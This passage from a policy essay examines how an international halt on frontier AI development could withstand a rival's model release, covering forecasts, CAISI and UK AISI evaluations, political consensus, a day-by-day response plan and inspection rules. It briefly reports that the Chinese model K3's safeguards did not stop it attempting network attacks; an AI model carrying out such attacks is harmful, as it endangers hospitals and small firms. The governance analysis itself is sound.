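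It is hard to forecast how soon a rival would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *The Scramble*, an essay on how a president might handle an AI emergency, guesses ten to fourteen months, because an American halt would slow China as well. A government that promised a year would create its own Sputnik moment if a rival caught up after seven months. It should therefore publish the whole range and explain what would make an early catch-up more likely.

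The evidence that warnings work is indirect. Even before K3, more Americans thought China was ahead in AI than thought America was, and most of the alarm over K3 came from politicians, investors and commentators. But no halt was stopping American companies from responding. A survey experiment could test the idea by showing some people a forecast before telling them about a Chinese breakthrough.

Warnings also hurt the government politically. Opponents would quote the forecast as an admission that the government planned to let China overtake America, perhaps while Congress was still debating the halt. A government might be tempted to leave the forecast out to win the vote, but the halt would then be easier to break.

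### Testing rival models quickly

After a release, the public first hears the developer's own claims. An independent body can check them, as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does for Chinese models. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after R1. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart took only a week to publish results on K3.

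CAISI gives models a set of tests and combines the results using a method inspired by item response theory, a statistical approach developed for exams. The method estimates how capable each model is and how hard each task is. On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(lead / 400)

If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

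These tests can correct a developer's claims. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and said its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But on a software test that CAISI wrote itself, so that the answers could not have leaked into training data, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

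Testing K3 in a week meant testing it less thoroughly. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected hacking tests, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. With so few tasks, the overall score is imprecise, but chance does not explain the gap with the best American models. K3 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 targets, while the best American models succeeded about half the time. A model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would fail on all 41 only about one time in twenty. These tests don't measure how close K3 was in other fields.

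Critics have grounds to question CAISI's independence. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. CAISI's listed duties include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American "dominance" of international standards. It also measures how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and put the figure for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking at about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. This measure may matter to buyers, but it is irrelevant to whether China has caught up.

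If CAISI had a reputation for flattering American companies, people would discount its reports during a halt that China was behind, even if they were accurate. But CAISI has also published findings less welcome to those companies. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. CAISI's joint work with Britain also makes it harder for one government to shape the results.

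There is little evidence yet that quick assessments calm politicians. The K3 results came out on 23 July, and Washington was still considering bans on Chinese open-weight models at the end of the month. The results may have done more to support the later calls for pacing, but nobody has shown that they did.

Under a halt, evaluators would need to measure a foreign model against the agreed limit as well as against American models. They would also need permission to publish. The MIRI draft lets the treaty's technical body share detailed results from members' declared models if its director thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. A reassuring result might not meet that test, although a government under pressure would badly need it. If a rival had pulled ahead, an accurate assessment would strengthen the case for ending the halt.

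### Giving leaders something else to do

A leader who answers a shock by doing nothing looks complacent. A government could prepare popular measures that leave the halt intact, such as stronger defences against hacking, better security at laboratories, export controls, and money for science teaching. If Kingdon is right that governments adopt whatever is already drafted, these measures must be drafted before the shock.

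The best evidence comes from the Sputnik crisis, which helped Eisenhower pass his education plan while he rejected much larger military proposals, though defence spending still rose. After Sverdlovsk, the United States increased defensive research on biological weapons instead of resuming production. That response is closer to what an AI halt would require.

UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and judged that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access. They tested it on a simulated network with no active defenders, so better defences might have stopped it. A government could respond to such a finding by helping hospitals and small firms fix their systems, without training a stronger model.

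Money spent in response to a shock could also improve the halt. *The Scramble* estimates that fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff work seriously on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and that a crisis could multiply that number by 100 to 1,000. Projects for inspecting data centres, prepared in advance, would be a good use of the first emergency funds.

A defensive programme could become a way around the halt. An agency that builds AI to find software flaws may ask for a more capable model, and then for permission to train one. Keeping defensive projects under the same limit would prevent this, but a government would find that hard to justify if the rival's attacks were improving. If the rival is a member of the agreement, it might also treat new export controls as a breach.

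### Agreement across parties and companies

Opposition politicians benefit from alarm when the president alone is responsible for the policy. If leaders of both parties had negotiated the halt and voted for it, each would find it harder to blame the other. They could also agree to receive the same intelligence briefing before commenting on a foreign rival's AI release. Eisenhower had Kennedy briefed in 1960, and Kennedy still alleged a missile gap, but he had never shared responsibility for the policy he was attacking. South Korea's more cautious elite is a better example of agreement helping restraint last, though that agreement depends on American protection.

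Such a consensus would leave out some important people. A presidential candidate who had no part in the deal could gain by denouncing it, and party leaders might then follow their voters. Support for AI development also seems to shift with the party in power, so a halt that both parties supported at first might lose that support after an election.

Companies are a separate problem because they could profit immediately from resuming development. In the emergency that *The Scramble* imagines, some tell the president they have no good plan for slowing down because competitors may undercut them. Written plans for stopping, agreed with the government in advance, would remove that excuse. The MIRI draft would let companies keep selling access to existing models, so they would lose less money and have less reason to lobby. But investors who had paid for growth would still lose money, and the release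 of a foreign model would let them argue for ending the halt on patriotic grounds.

### A hypothetical first month

Suppose the United States and China have joined a halt on the terms of MIRI's draft, and Congress has put the limits into law. A Chinese company then releases an open-weight model that seems too capable to be legal.

| Day | Who must act | What they must say or decide |
|---|---|---|
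| 1 | White House and evaluators | Remind the public of the forecast, start testing, name a date for results and notify Beijing |
| 2 | Beijing; leaders of both American parties | Acknowledge the notice within 36 hours; repeat or drop their support for the halt |
| 3–4 | President and security advisers | Allow or refuse an emergency exemption before the results arrive |
| 5–6 | Beijing | Explain within five days how the company built the model |
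| 7 | Evaluators | Publish whether the model exceeds the limit and how certain they are |
| 8–14 | Executive Council; Congress | Approve or block an inspection; hold hearings on repeal |
| 15–21 | President and Congress | Pass the prepared measures on defence and security |
| 22–30 | President | Decide whether the evidence justifies resuming, and publish the reasons |

Opponents of the halt would not need even a day to find their argument. When thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, Alibaba's chief executive had already announced a plan to pursue it. The American Enterprise Institute cited his plan to argue that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

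The halt would be most likely to break on the third or fourth day. Eisenhower asked for the Army's rocket four days after Sputnik, and Kennedy ordered underground tests four days after the Soviets resumed testing. K3's evaluators needed seven days, so a president might have to decide before independent evaluators could say how good the model was. The halt would probably break through a limited exemption, such as permission for one company to train a matching model for defence, because that would look moderate and need no vote on repeal. A statute could prevent such an early decision by forbidding exemptions until evaluators had published a first finding, provided they had to publish it within a few days.

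Beijing's explanation might not establish whether the company trained the model before the halt, broke the rules, or stayed within the computing limit by finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a legal training run could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing two years earlier. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but secret research by a few people would be hard to detect.

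The second dangerous moment comes when the United States asks to inspect. Under the draft, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call, but the Council can make that call only by consensus. If its only members are the United States and China, Beijing can block an inspection of its own site. A refusal would look like guilt and could do more to end the halt than the model itself.

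If China had never joined the halt, there would be no deadlines, no required explanation and no right to inspect. *The Scramble* predicts that a president in an AI emergency would rely on existing tools such as spies, satellites and export data, and would decide at the pace of the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis. Washington could ask questions through the US–China incident channel, but Beijing would not have to answer them.

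It is also unclear who would resolve a dispute if the evidence were inconclusive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, objects that the plan contains no decision procedures. MIRI's draft has procedures, which are needed because two countries distrust each other, but they can end in deadlock between those countries.

### Could the same barriers block a real alarm?

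The strongest objection to these measures is that they could lead a country to ignore a real danger. If officials have warned for years to expect foreign releases, and law and party agreements make a reversal slow, the country may keep its halt while a rival gains a decisive lead.

The barriers are still necessary if a halt is to last for long. If each alarm has a chance b of breaking the halt, the chance of surviving n alarms is:

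(1 − b)^n

If a halt faces one false alarm a year for the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, and each alarm has a 10 per cent chance of ending it, the halt has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving. Barriers to reversal that cut the risk from each alarm to 2 per cent would raise the chance of survival to 67 per cent. But the same barriers might also cut the chance of responding in time to a real alarm by four-fifths, from 50 to 10 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that making reversal harder cannot answer the objection.

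One response is to rely more on measures that help people tell the two kinds of alarm apart. Forecasts and technical tests can do this because they can show whether a model has arrived early or far exceeds the limit. Laws and party agreements mostly add delay, whatever the evidence. This favours putting more effort into evaluators and intelligence, with a legal delay just long enough for them to report. However, tests of a released model cannot reveal a stronger one that the rival has kept secret.

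Supporters can also reply that a short delay carries little risk. In the AI Futures Project's plan, inspectors would locate about 98.5 per cent of all AI chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a country using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If so, a month of checking would hardly matter. The estimate holds only if inspections work and no breakthrough makes small numbers of chips far more powerful. It does not apply to a rival outside the agreement, which could use all its chips openly.

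A country would also risk less by waiting if it kept the means to resume. MIRI's draft would keep existing chips in monitored facilities instead of destroying them, so a country could restart fairly quickly after a real alarm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a cheater could also restart quickly.

MIRI's answer to a real alarm is to stop the rival instead of racing it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes sanctions and, if other methods fail, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Members would agree not to retaliate against justified operations. This might work against a small country, but an attack on Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. If China had never joined, it would not have agreed to refrain from retaliating.

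None of these replies explains how a leader could act on a secret warning. Eisenhower had photographs that justified calm but could not show them to an alarmed public. A president under a halt might have the opposite problem, with intelligence about a hidden Chinese project and a Congress that saw no reason to reopen the law. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, but they offer no rule for choosing.
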